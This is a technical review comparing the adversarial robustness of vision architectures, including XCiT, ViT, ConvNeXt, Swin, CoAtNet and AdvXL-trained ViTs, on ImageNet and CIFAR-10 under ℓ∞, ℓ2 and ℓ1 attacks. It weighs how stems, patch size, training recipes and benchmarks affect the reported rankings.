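XCiT-S12 is 4.0 points less accurate than ViT-S against ℓ∞ attacks under the usual training recipe, but 3.9 points more accurate under the light one. Their ranking also reverses against ℓ2 attacks. PoolFormer, which has neither attention nor convolution in its blocks, has the highest accuracy against both attacks under the usual recipe and the lowest under the light one. A ranking from a single recipe is therefore weak evidence about the architectures.

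To choose a base architecture before tuning the recipe, Debenedetti and colleagues trained several networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with APGD on cross-entropy. ViT-S reached 33.3% robust accuracy, and CaiT-S12, which adds separate class-token layers but no convolutions, reached 35.8%. XCiT-S12 reached 54.8%. They credited its gain over CaiT-S12 to cross-covariance attention, but XCiT also differs from CaiT in its stem and local convolutions, so any of the three changes could be responsible. XCiT-S12 led ViT-S by 21.5 points in this test but trailed it by 4.0 points on the full dataset with a similar recipe.

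Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on how well a cheap attack works during training. Adversarial training with one attack step teaches little if that step finds only weak perturbations. They measured this with

$$d_k=\frac{\mathcal L(x+\delta_k)-\mathcal L(x+\delta_{200})}{\mathcal L(x+\delta_{200})},$$

where δ_k is the perturbation that PGD finds in k steps. A value near zero means that k steps do almost as much damage as 200. One-step attacks came closer to the 200-step loss on XCiT-S12 than on a ResNet-50 with GELU, and XCiT-S12 also ended up more robust.

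This may help explain why some training runs succeed, but it does not favour hybrids, because ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, was similarly easy to attack in a few steps. The same XCiT-S12 became much harder to attack this way when trained with heavy augmentation, so how well a short attack works depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture.

### XCiT's lead over ViT may come from its stem

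XCiT-S12 turns pixels into tokens with the same four 3×3 convolutions that Singh and colleagues later gave ViT-S. The two stems differ only in the final 1×1 projection and possibly the normalisation. Comparing XCiT-S12 with the original ViT-S therefore changes both the stem and the trunk.

The stem could account for most of the 3.9-point lead. It raised ViT-S by 2.6 to 5.2 points under Singh and colleagues' four recipes. The 2.6-point gain is the most relevant because it comes from the only one of the four that starts from random weights, as the light recipe does. That leaves 1.3 points for everything else in XCiT, including the convolutions and attention in the trunk, which is close to sampling error. XCiT-S12 may also have benefited from having 4 million more parameters than ViT-S, mostly in the two layers that gather the class token, and from the light recipe, which Debenedetti and colleagues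 had tuned on an XCiT.

A ViT-S with a convolutional stem also does better than XCiT-S12 in absolute terms, although under a different recipe. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with the same stem makes a useful third column, since it has depthwise convolutions but no attention:

| | XCiT-S12 | ViT-S, convolutional stem | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | clean pre-training | clean pre-training |
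| Adversarial epochs | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| Training attack | one-step FGSM | two-step APGD | two-step APGD |
| Attack radius | rises over 10 epochs | full from the start | full from the start |
| Augmentation | crop, flip, colour | crop | crop |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial passes per image | 220 | 150 | 150 |
| Clean accuracy | 72.3% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 41.8% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
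| ℓ2 | 46.2% | 47.1% | 46.2% |
| ℓ1 | 22.7% | 23.2% | 26.9% |

The plain ViT-S leads by 2.5 points under ℓ∞, but the recipes differ in too many ways to attribute the lead to its trunk. Some of the differences can be roughly adjusted for. With the same three augmentations as XCiT-S12, ViT-S scored 43.6%. Training with one attack step instead of two lowered a ConvNeXt-T's score by 1.1 points, and a similar drop would put ViT-S at 42.5%, within sampling error of XCiT-S12. Clean pre-training probably helped ViT-S as well, while the light recipe included its own measures to make training from random weights work.

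Checkpoint selection may have slightly favoured XCiT-S12. Debenedetti and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best test-set accuracy against a one-step attack, whereas Singh and colleagues used separate images to choose theirs. The effect is probably small because the final figures come from a much stronger attack.

There is no good evidence that XCiT's trunk is more robust than a ViT's when both have a convolutional stem. XCiT-S12 and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S match in robustness under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, which suggests that cross-covariance attention may not be essential, but this is weak evidence at most because the two models were trained with different recipes.

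Two more runs under the light recipe, a ViT-S with a convolutional stem and an XCiT-S12 with a patch stem, would largely separate the effects of the stem and the rest of the network when compared with the existing pair. El-Nouby and colleagues have shown that the patch-stem XCiT trains well on clean images. Debenedetti and colleagues needed 19.5 hours on 64 TPUv4 cores to train XCiT-S12 adversarially, so the runs would require a modest amount of computation for a large laboratory.

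### Larger XCiTs

Wider XCiTs are more robust, but plain ViTs of similar size are more robust still under Singh and colleagues' recipe, even with a patch stem. "Passes" counts only adversarial training, so it excludes the clean training that produced each ViT's starting weights. XCiT had no such pretraining.

| Network | Stem | Parameters | Passes per image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
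| XCiT-M12 | Convolutional | 46M | 220 | 45.2% | 48.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT-M | Patch | 39M | 150 | 47.2% | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| ViT-M | Convolutional | 40M | 150 | 48.8% | 50.6% | 28.1% |
| XCiT-L12 | Convolutional | 104M | 330 | 47.6% | 49.4% | 23.7% |
| ViT-B | Patch | 87M | 150 | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B | Convolutional | 87M | 150 | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |

Singh and colleagues list XCiT-L12 as trained with one attack step, but Debenedetti and colleagues used two steps to get the 47.6% result, for a total of 330 passes. Part of XCiT-L12's gain over XCiT-M12 therefore comes from a stronger training attack.

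The ViTs' lead in ℓ1 accuracy, between 5.4 and 9.4 points, is the largest difference in the table. Heavy augmentation may explain part of this lead, since it raised the ℓ1 accuracy of the convolutional-stem versions of ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T by 2.7 and 4.9 points. XCiT was trained with only light augmentation, so its low ℓ1 accuracy may not be due to its architecture.

After 300 epochs, the convolutional-stem ViT-S reached 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 47.6% for XCiT-L12, the largest XCiT. The ViT-S also used over a quarter less computation in adversarial training, estimated by multiplying the number of passes by each network's FLOPs. It needs about 5 billion FLOPs per prediction, while XCiT-L12 needs 19 billion. Singh and colleagues' released ViTs are therefore a better starting point than the released XCiTs for someone who just wants a robust isotropic network.

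XCiT might still perform well if trained with Singh and colleagues' recipe, which added 6.1 points to a patch-stem ViT-S and 4.2 to a patch-stem ConvNeXt-T. A similar gain would bring XCiT-S12 to between 46% and 48%, level with the convolutional-stem ViT-S. Testing this would be fairly easy because clean XCiT weights are available in timm.

### Swin, a borderline case

Comparing Swin with ConvNeXt separates the effect of attention from that of the network's overall layout. Both have 4×4 patches and four stages, but Swin's blocks mix positions by attention within small windows. Every second block shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders.

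Swin counts as a hybrid only under a loose definition. Its blocks contain no convolution over positions, but between stages it concatenates each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, which is equivalent to a 2×2 convolution with stride 2. Its windowed attention also resembles convolution because each output depends only on nearby positions. Swin is best treated as an attention network with a convolutional layout, so its results cannot show what happens when a block contains both operations.

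The closest comparison between Swin and ConvNeXt comes from Chang Liu, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, who trained the base size of each for 300 epochs with three attack steps. Both networks have a patch stem, about 88 million parameters and about 15.5 billion FLOPs. Singh and colleagues list these results:

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.0% | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
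| Swin-B | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |

Under ℓ∞, the two networks are effectively tied, differing by 17 images out of 5,000. Swin-B is 3.2 points better under ℓ2 and 2.7 points better under ℓ1. Those gaps exceed sampling error, but each network was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference would remain after retraining.

A convolutional stem can bring ConvNeXt-B about level with Swin-B. Singh and colleagues' version with three-step training scored 56.3% under ℓ∞, 49.4% under ℓ2 and 23.6% under ℓ1. It matches or slightly exceeds Swin-B under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and trails it by 0.3 points under ℓ1. Swin-B might also improve with a convolutional stem, but Singh and colleagues report no such model.

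Swin also helps to explain why ConvNeXt-B is better under ℓ∞, the attack seen in training, and ViT-B is better under ℓ2 and ℓ1, which are unseen. The trade-off may not be due to convolution and attention, because ConvNeXt-B also has stages and ViT-B doesn't. EasyRobust, a public library of robust models, has a ViT-B and a Swin-B, which uses attention but has stages. The table shows how each network with stages differs, in points, from the ViT-B trained by the same group. All four networks have patch stems.

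| Comparison | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B minus ViT-B (EasyRobust, 90 epochs) | +5.1 | −2.8 | −9.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B minus ViT-B (Singh and colleagues, 50 epochs) | +4.3 | −3.6 | −9.4 |

The two rows show that replacing ViT-B with Swin-B changes robustness in almost the same way as replacing it with ConvNeXt-B, although Swin-B keeps attention. The trade-off is therefore more likely to come from features that Swin and ConvNeXt share: smaller patches, a grid that shrinks in stages, and local mixing of positions. These results don't separate the effects of the three features.

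Reported figures for EasyRobust's Swin-B differ. Singh and colleagues give 48.1% robust accuracy and 90 epochs of training, while Debenedetti and colleagues give 47.4% and 300 epochs, so they may have tested different checkpoints. By either figure, this Swin-B is at least eight points less robust under ℓ∞ than the one by Chang Liu and colleagues. The training recipe therefore affects Swin-B's robustness far more than the choice between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, which are 0.3 points apart.

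## What other tests of hybrids show, and how far they carry over

CoAtNet is missing from the adversarial results on ImageNet, but it appears in tests on smaller datasets. Some researchers have attacked other hybrids that had only ordinary training, and others have fine-tuned pre-trained hybrids for robustness. None of these studies replaces an adversarial training run on ImageNet, though some are more useful to a designer than others.

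### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette against ℓ∞ PGD at a radius of 8/255. Every network trained for 100 epochs with AdamW and the same type of learning-rate schedule. They also tested the networks against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which were not used in training. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent. The last column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

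| Network | Mixes positions by | Clean | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) | ℓ2 (PGD) | ℓ1 (PGD) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | both | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| CoAtNet | both | 77.73 | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |
| ViT | attention | 78.76 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| CCT | attention, after a convolutional stem | 81.23 | 40.97 | 28.29 | 34.59 | 26.82 |
| VGG | convolution | 84.30 | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
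| BoTNet | both | 80.76 | 42.95 | 25.84 | 27.38 | 23.15 |
| ResNet | convolution | 87.92 | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |
| CvT | both | 73.76 | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |

CoAtNet ranks second of the 20 networks under ℓ2, under ℓ1 and in the worst case. It ranks 12th under ℓ∞, the attack used in training, where the top four are all pure convolutional networks. The study classes PVTv2, the overall leader, as a transformer, but PVTv2 is also a hybrid because its feed-forward layers contain depthwise convolutions. The best network without convolution in its trunk is the plain ViT, which is 2.9 points behind CoAtNet in the worst case.

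However, not all hybrids do well. BoTNet ranks 13th in the worst case, and CvT ranks last, more than five points below ResNet.

BoTNet is the most informative of these because it is a ResNet that replaces the 3×3 convolutions in its last stage with attention. Compared with ResNet, it loses about 2.5 points under ℓ∞ but gains 8.3 under ℓ2 and 11.5 under ℓ1. This would be good evidence for attention late in the trunk if both networks process the small images on equally fine grids.

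CCT instead provides evidence about the stem. It leads the plain ViT by 3.0 points under ℓ∞ but trails it by 2.6 under ℓ2 and 4.7 under ℓ1, whereas on ImageNet the convolutional stem helped ViT-S in all three norms. The two networks are not matched in size, since CCT has 3.8 million parameters and the ViT has 9.8 million. CCT's stem also includes max-pooling, the likely cause of ResNet-50's poor ℓ2 accuracy.

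### How much of CoAtNet's result comes from attention

Each of CoAtNet's four stages can use either convolution or attention, which allows a cleaner test. Liu, Tang and colleagues trained four versions with different numbers of attention stages. The table also includes the CoAtNet from the main comparison, which has the usual layout of two convolutional stages followed by two attention stages.

| Stages of CoAtNet | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst case |
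|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolution | 79.14 | 35.59 | 29.03 | 38.68 | 27.64 |
| Second stage attention, the rest convolution | 78.71 | 34.56 | 27.84 | 37.19 | 26.69 |
| Second and third attention, the rest convolution | 77.84 | 37.89 | 31.61 | 39.88 | 29.96 |
| First convolution, the rest attention | 74.25 | 37.27 | 31.95 | 40.15 | 30.30 |
| CoAtNet from the main comparison | 77.73 | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |

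They conclude that more attention layers may improve robustness to unseen attacks. The trend is uneven, though, and the placement of the layers seems to matter as much as their number. A single attention stage gives slightly worse results than none, and the usual layout beats the version with three attention stages under every attack.

Most of CoAtNet's lead over ResNet does not depend on attention. CoAtNet is 17.9 points better than ResNet in the worst case, and the version with four convolutional stages is 13.3 points better. Comparing a hybrid with an old convolutional network is therefore a poor way to measure the value of mixing convolution and attention. ConvNeXt is the fairer comparison for CoAtNet on ImageNet.

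Patch size has an even larger effect. Liu, Tang and colleagues also changed the patches of PVTv2 and ViT and left the rest of each design alone:

| Network | Patch size | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 4×4 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| PVTv2 | 2×2 | 44.04 | 32.49 | 39.63 | 31.16 |
| PVTv2 | 1×1 | 46.58 | 23.47 | 24.76 | 21.10 |
| ViT | 8×8 | 35.04 | 32.74 | 42.61 | 30.72 |
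| ViT | 4×4 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| ViT | 2×2 | 37.95 | 25.36 | 30.15 | 23.78 |

With single-pixel patches, PVTv2 has a higher ℓ∞ accuracy than any of the 20 networks in the main comparison, but it drops from first to about 14th in worst-case accuracy. The finer grid alone changes its profile from that of a transformer to that of a ResNet.

ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B showed the same trade-off against ViT-B on ImageNet, and their smaller patches were one of three possible causes. The CIFAR-10 result makes patch size a strong candidate. Training a ViT-S with 8×8 patches on ImageNet would test this directly, but it would take far more computation because there would be four times as many tokens.

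### Why the CIFAR-10 ranking may not hold on ImageNet

The unseen attacks in this study pose a different problem from those on ImageNet. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can exceed the training limit of 8/255 on up to 74% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 11% for an ImageNet image under the usual budgets. For ℓ1, the shares are 42% and 3%. An attacker can therefore make changes above the training limit across much of a CIFAR-10 image, but only in a small part of an ImageNet image.

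The ℓ2 and ℓ1 figures are probably too high as well, since they come from PGD alone. Under ℓ∞, where Liu, Tang and colleagues ran both attacks, AutoAttack accuracy was 7 to 11 points lower than PGD accuracy. If PGD overstates the accuracy of some networks more than others under ℓ2 and ℓ1, the ranking could change.

A change of dataset can also reverse a ranking. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CoAtNet did worse than all six pure convolutional networks on images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and noise. On Imagenette, which has full-size photographs, it was among the networks that beat those six.

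The only test on full ImageNet compared a ViT with a ResNet. The ViT led by 4.7 points in the worst case (24.77% against 20.08%), compared with 14.9 points on CIFAR-10. If the advantages of hybrids shrink by the same proportion, CoAtNet's 2.9-point lead over the plain ViT would fall to about one point. That is a reason to include CoAtNet in an ImageNet comparison, but a weak reason to choose it before seeing the results.

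### The weight-sparsity explanation

Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute the good results of PVTv2 and CoAtNet to sparse weights (most of the weights are close to zero). They start from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. When this complexity is high, accuracy on new images can be much lower than accuracy on training images.

For linear classifiers with weights θ, where ‖θ‖_p is at most Θ, they cite the bound

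$$R(\hat{\mathcal F})\;\le\;R(\mathcal F)+\epsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here R(𝓕) is the complexity without an attack, R(𝓕̂) the complexity under attack, d the number of input values and n the number of training images. The last term reflects the fact that an ℓ∞ attack can change the score by at most ε‖θ‖₁. If the limit applies to the ℓ2 norm of the weights, ‖θ‖₁ can be as large as √d · Θ, and √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224×224 one. If the limit applies to the ℓ1 norm (p = 1), this factor disappears. A lower bound of the same form shows that the dependence on d is unavoidable for other values of p.

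They then derive a similar bound for a simplified transformer block with one attention module and one further layer. This bound also no longer depends explicitly on d when the ℓ1 norms of both parts are limited. The derivation treats the attention module as a matrix with a bounded norm, although in a real transformer the attention weights change with every image.

The theory does not explain CoAtNet's strength against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, the result it is meant to explain, because its bound concerns new images under the same ℓ∞ attack. Sparsity can make a model less robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, since a linear classifier that relies on a few inputs is easier to fool than one that spreads the same total weight over many. A small ℓ1 norm also does not require sparse weights, because many tiny weights can satisfy the same limit.

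In the trained CoAtNet, the weights that produce queries, keys and values are the sparsest, and the convolutional weights are the least sparse. These measurements are suggestive at best because they count the weights below 1% of the largest one, so a single very large weight can make a network look sparse.

Liu, Tang and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty to make a ResNet's weights sparser. Its robustness to the mix of attacks rose by only about 2 points, whereas ResNet trails some of the transformers by 10 to 20 points, and clean accuracy fell as the penalty grew. On ImageNet, the ViT and the ResNet were almost equally sparse, at 0.95 and 0.92, yet the ViT still led by 4.7 points. A designer therefore has little reason to choose a network, or add a penalty, to get sparse weights.

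### Attacks on networks with ordinary training

Several early studies attacked public models that had not been adversarially trained. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found that adding convolutional features to a ViT raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust. They tested a ViT-B with a ResNet-50 stem, and T2T-ViT, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring ones. Both have a pure-attention trunk, so the finding applies more to stems than to hybrids.

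Their explanation is that the added modules helped the ViTs pick up fine patterns, which are useful for classification but easy for an attacker to alter. They also filtered the perturbations from PGD to keep only high or only low spatial frequencies, and found that plain ViTs withstood the high-frequency ones better than convolutional networks did.

Shao and colleagues also report that robust accuracy was 12.9% for T2T-ViT with 14 transformer blocks and 20.8% with 24. The larger model is also wider and has 64 million parameters instead of 22 million, so the extra blocks are not the only possible cause of the higher accuracy.

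When ViT-S was adversarially trained on ImageNet, a convolutional stem had the opposite effect, raising ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.1 points after 300 epochs. The stems differ greatly in depth, but the training matters too. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, however fragile, while adversarial training penalises fragile patterns. An adversarially trained network therefore need not depend on fine detail just because its stem can detect it. The filtered attack would be a good test of this on the robust models that Singh and colleagues released.

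Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such studies compared networks of different sizes with different training. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has the architecture of ViT-S, before and after adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Network | Ordinary training, radius 0.001 | Ordinary training, radius 4/255 | Adversarial training, radius 4/255 |
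|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 17.8% | 0.0% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | not reported | not reported | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 22.1% | 0.0% | 35.5% |

Without adversarial training, DeiT-S and the ResNet both score zero at the standard radius of 4/255, so researchers compare them under much weaker attacks. At a radius of 0.001, about a sixteenth of the standard one, DeiT-S leads by 4.3 points. After adversarial training, it leads the ResNet with ReLU by 9.1 points but ties with the ResNet with GELU, so changing the activation function was enough to remove the lead.

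Adversarial training can also fail in ways that testing a normally trained network cannot reveal. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with heavy augmentation, training collapsed and the model reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Increasing the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%.

Even with weak attacks, the ranking of ordinary networks depends on the attack. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) tested ten networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Its "hybrids" were a ViT with a ResNet stem, two sizes of T2T-ViT, and TNT, which runs a small transformer inside each patch. Under one-step FGSM at a radius of 1/255, the hybrids were the most robust group. Under ten-step PGD at the same radius, a plain ViT was the most robust, and the ResNets beat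 the ViT with a ResNet stem. At 4/255, PGD fooled every network on at least 98.4% of the images.

The ViT with a ResNet stem also shows how easily an attack can give a false impression of robustness. It misclassified every image under PGD at 4/255. When Aldahdooh and colleagues denoised the attacked images first, its error fell to 12.3%, the lowest of the ten networks. When the attack accounted for the denoising, its error rose to 89.6%, the highest of the ten.

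### Hybrid-DeiT and distribution shift

Bai and colleagues also built Hybrid-DeiT by feeding the output of a late ResNet-18 block into a small DeiT. It has about 21 million parameters, close to DeiT-S and ResNet-50, and all three networks had the same ordinary training recipe.

Hybrid-DeiT scored between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on images that differ from the training photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, Hybrid-DeiT beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points, while DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 7.7. On Stylized-ImageNet, their leads over ResNet-50 were 2.5 and 4.8 points. The hybrid therefore had about half of the pure transformer's advantage on the stylised images, but only a seventh on the hard photographs.

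The study did not report attacks on Hybrid-DeiT, so its results for that model are not evidence about adversarial robustness. Its comparison of DeiT-S with ResNet-50 shows why robustness to shifted images cannot be used to infer robustness to attack. DeiT-S kept its lead on shifted images whatever recipe the ResNet used, but its lead under attack disappeared with a change of activation function.

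### Fine-tuning pre-trained hybrids

The most useful indirect evidence comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, because it includes modern convolutional networks and starts from pre-trained weights, as the best ImageNet recipes do. The benchmark combines 40 pre-trained networks with two losses and three fine-tuning methods on six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. Training used ten-step APGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The tests covered clean images, ordinary corruptions, and AutoAttack in all three norms at the usual ImageNet radii, which gave 7,200 measurements.

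The benchmark combines results across datasets and tests using a Borda score, which gives a configuration points for each configuration it beats. The table shows the top three in each size class after 50 epochs of fine-tuning all the weights. The overall ranking includes 80 configurations. The last column converts the published sum of accuracies into an average over the six datasets and five tests.

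| Size (parameters) | Network | Labelled pre-training data | Loss | Overall rank | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (80–90M) | ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k | TRADES | 1 | 66.0% |
| | CoAtNet-2 | ImageNet-12k, then 1k | TRADES | 2 | 62.5% |
| | CoAtNet-2 | ImageNet-12k | TRADES | 3 | 62.9% |
| Medium (25–30M) | ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | TRADES | 14 | 55.0% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-1k | TRADES | 15 | 52.0% |
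| | ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-22k | TRADES | 20 | 50.2% |
| Small (5–10M) | CoaT-T | ImageNet-1k | TRADES | 18 | 52.8% |
| | EdgeNeXt-S | ImageNet-1k | TRADES | 23 | 48.9% |
| | EdgeNeXt-S | ImageNet-1k | standard | 33 | 42.9% |

Among the large networks, CoAtNet-2 ranks second to ConvNeXt-B, ahead of every ViT and Swin. The two were pre-trained on different data, so the gap of about three points between them may not come from the architecture. The comparison is fairer in the medium class, where CoAtNet-0 and one of the ConvNeXt-T models both had supervised pre-training on ImageNet-1k, and only the ConvNeXt-T made the top three.

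Hybrids do best among the small networks. CoaT-T, which combines convolution and attention, has a higher average accuracy than a ConvNeXt-T with at least two and a half times as many parameters. The benchmark classes EdgeNeXt as a convolutional network in its tables and as a hybrid in its discussion. EdgeNeXt's blocks contain both convolution and attention, including attention across channels like XCiT's, so the top three small configurations all use hybrids. This is the best available reason to try a hybrid on ImageNet when a robust network must have under 10 million parameters.

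However, only five of the benchmark's 40 pre-trained networks are labeled hybrids, compared with 18 attention networks and 17 convolutional ones. Two of the five are CoAtNet-2 with different pre-training, so an average for hybrids reflects CoAtNet more than hybrids in general.

The same problem affects a claim that hybrids generalise more consistently across attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* bases this claim on the correlation between a group's rankings in different tests, which averages 0.87 for hybrids, 0.82 for attention networks and 0.74 for convolutional ones. A high correlation means that hybrids that rank high in one test tend to rank high in others, not that hybrids lose less accuracy when the attack changes. A group of ten configurations ranging from tiny to large networks would probably have a high correlation anyway, because the large ones do best in most tests.

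The choice of loss also affects the comparison. The TRADES loss improved the rankings of convolutional networks and hybrids but made little difference to attention networks. Singh and colleagues trained with the standard loss, so an ImageNet trial of CoAtNet should include both losses, with ConvNeXt trained with each as the control.

Networks adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet took the top three places after five epochs of fine-tuning, and also when only the final classifier was trained. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, however, the best of them ranked ninth. All five of these networks were purely convolutional or purely attention-based, so the benchmark does not show how a hybrid would perform after the same pre-training.

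## Whether the choice still matters for the largest robust models

The largest networks that Singh and colleagues trained with both stems have just under 90 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet. Wang's billion-parameter ViT, trained on more than a billion images, reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, 11.4 points above the best earlier network. That gain is far larger than any stem has added to a ViT, but Wang reports no run with a convolutional stem, so the stem's value at this scale is unknown.

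### How AdvXL reached 71.0%

Wang's training method, AdvXL, has two stages because adversarial training on billions of full-size images would take too much compute. A long first stage uses small images and weak attacks, and a short second stage uses 224×224 images and three-step PGD.

By default, the first stage lasts 200 epochs on 112×112 images with a one-step attack. At this resolution, a ViT with 16×16 patches processes 49 tokens per image instead of 196. For ViT-B, the schedule used a quarter of the compute of full-resolution training, and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 2.0 points lower (52.5% against 54.5%). Adding a second or third attack step in the first stage made almost no difference. Without the second stage, accuracy was only 39.3%.

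Wang also tried saving compute by hiding 75% of the patches at random, but this gave only 46.5%. Hiding patches would also be a problem with a convolutional stem, because overlapping convolutions would carry information from hidden patches into visible ones. Shrinking the image avoids this problem.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang used the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. The encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the ViT is trained to map an attacked image close to the vector of its own caption and far from the vectors of other captions.

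Wang scaled up the model, the data and the training length in steps. All these networks also trained on ImageNet-1k, and the accuracies are under 20-step PGD:

| Network | Added data | Images seen in the first stage | Compute (10¹⁹ FLOPs) | ℓ∞ (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 54.9% |
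| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1k alone, going from ViT-B to ViT-H takes eleven times the compute and adds 2.4 points. More data and longer training then add 13.3 points to ViT-H. ImageNet-21k adds 1.4 points to ViT-L even when the number of images seen stays the same.

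The 71.0% model, ViT-g/14, saw 5.12 billion images at 84×84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336. ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% with the same schedule. (Wang lists it at 304 million parameters, but that is the usual size of ViT-L. ViT-H normally has about 630 million.)

AdvXL's lead under unseen attacks depends on the image size used for the comparison. The previous best network in both norms was a ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem, tested at 320×320:

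| Network | Test size | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 224 | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 320 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | not stated | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Testing at 320 pixels instead of 224 alone adds 9.2 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1, about as much as a convolutional stem added to the small networks. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets stay fixed while the image has twice as many pixels, so the attacks become weaker relative to the image. Wang's margins of 14.2 and 12.9 points use the 320-pixel results. That seems fair for a ViT that finished training at 336 pixels, but with the 224-pixel results the margins would be 23.4 and 24.5 points.

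### What changes between ViT and ConvNeXt

Wang describes the AdvXL model as a "vanilla" ViT and mentions no change to its stem, so it almost certainly uses patches. The only comparison of architectures is between ViT and ConvNeXt, both trained with the two-stage schedule:

| Training data | ViT | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt's lead (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ViT-B/16, 52.5% | ConvNeXt-B, 54.2% | +1.7 |
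| ImageNet-1k and LAION-400M | ViT-L/16, 62.2% | ConvNeXt-L, 58.5% | −3.7 |

Wang concludes that ConvNeXt's advantage fades with scale and uses ViT for the largest runs. The reversal is large, but attention may not be the reason, because the larger ViT also has more parameters than its ConvNeXt counterpart. The two base models are about the same size, while ViT-L has roughly 300 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L has 198 million.

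The small training images may also put ConvNeXt at a disadvantage. At 112×112 pixels, its last stage has a grid of about 3×3 positions, so most of each 7×7 kernel falls outside the grid. Wang also had to leave out Swin because its 7×7 attention windows no longer fit. A ViT keeps a 7×7 grid throughout its trunk. Image size can't be the whole explanation, since ConvNeXt-B led after the same low-resolution training, but it could matter more in a run that spends longer at low resolution.

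### What the leaderboard can and cannot tell a designer

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists 29 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with their AutoAttack results at 4/255. The list, which comes with version 1.1.1 of the software, omits a few models from the online leaderboard. Its newest dated entries are from September 2024. The project's code was last updated on 31 March 2025, according to an August 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

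The leaderboard seems to have changed little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 30 ImageNet entries as of July 2026, the newest from 2024. AdvXL was apparently not among them, because its largest model reaches 83.9% clean accuracy, while the highest clean accuracy calculated from Bunzel's figures is 81.48%. The top model on the leaderboard is therefore not necessarily the most robust network available in 2026.

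The table lists the leading single networks, with AdvXL added at the top, followed by selected smaller ones. "Images seen" counts repeats and covers adversarial training only.

| Network | Stem | Trunk | Parameters | Training data | Images seen | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g/14, Wang | 14×14 patches | attention | 1,013M | ImageNet-1k, DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 71.0% |
| Swin-L, Xu and colleagues | 4×4 patches | windowed attention | 197M | not listed | not listed | 59.7% |
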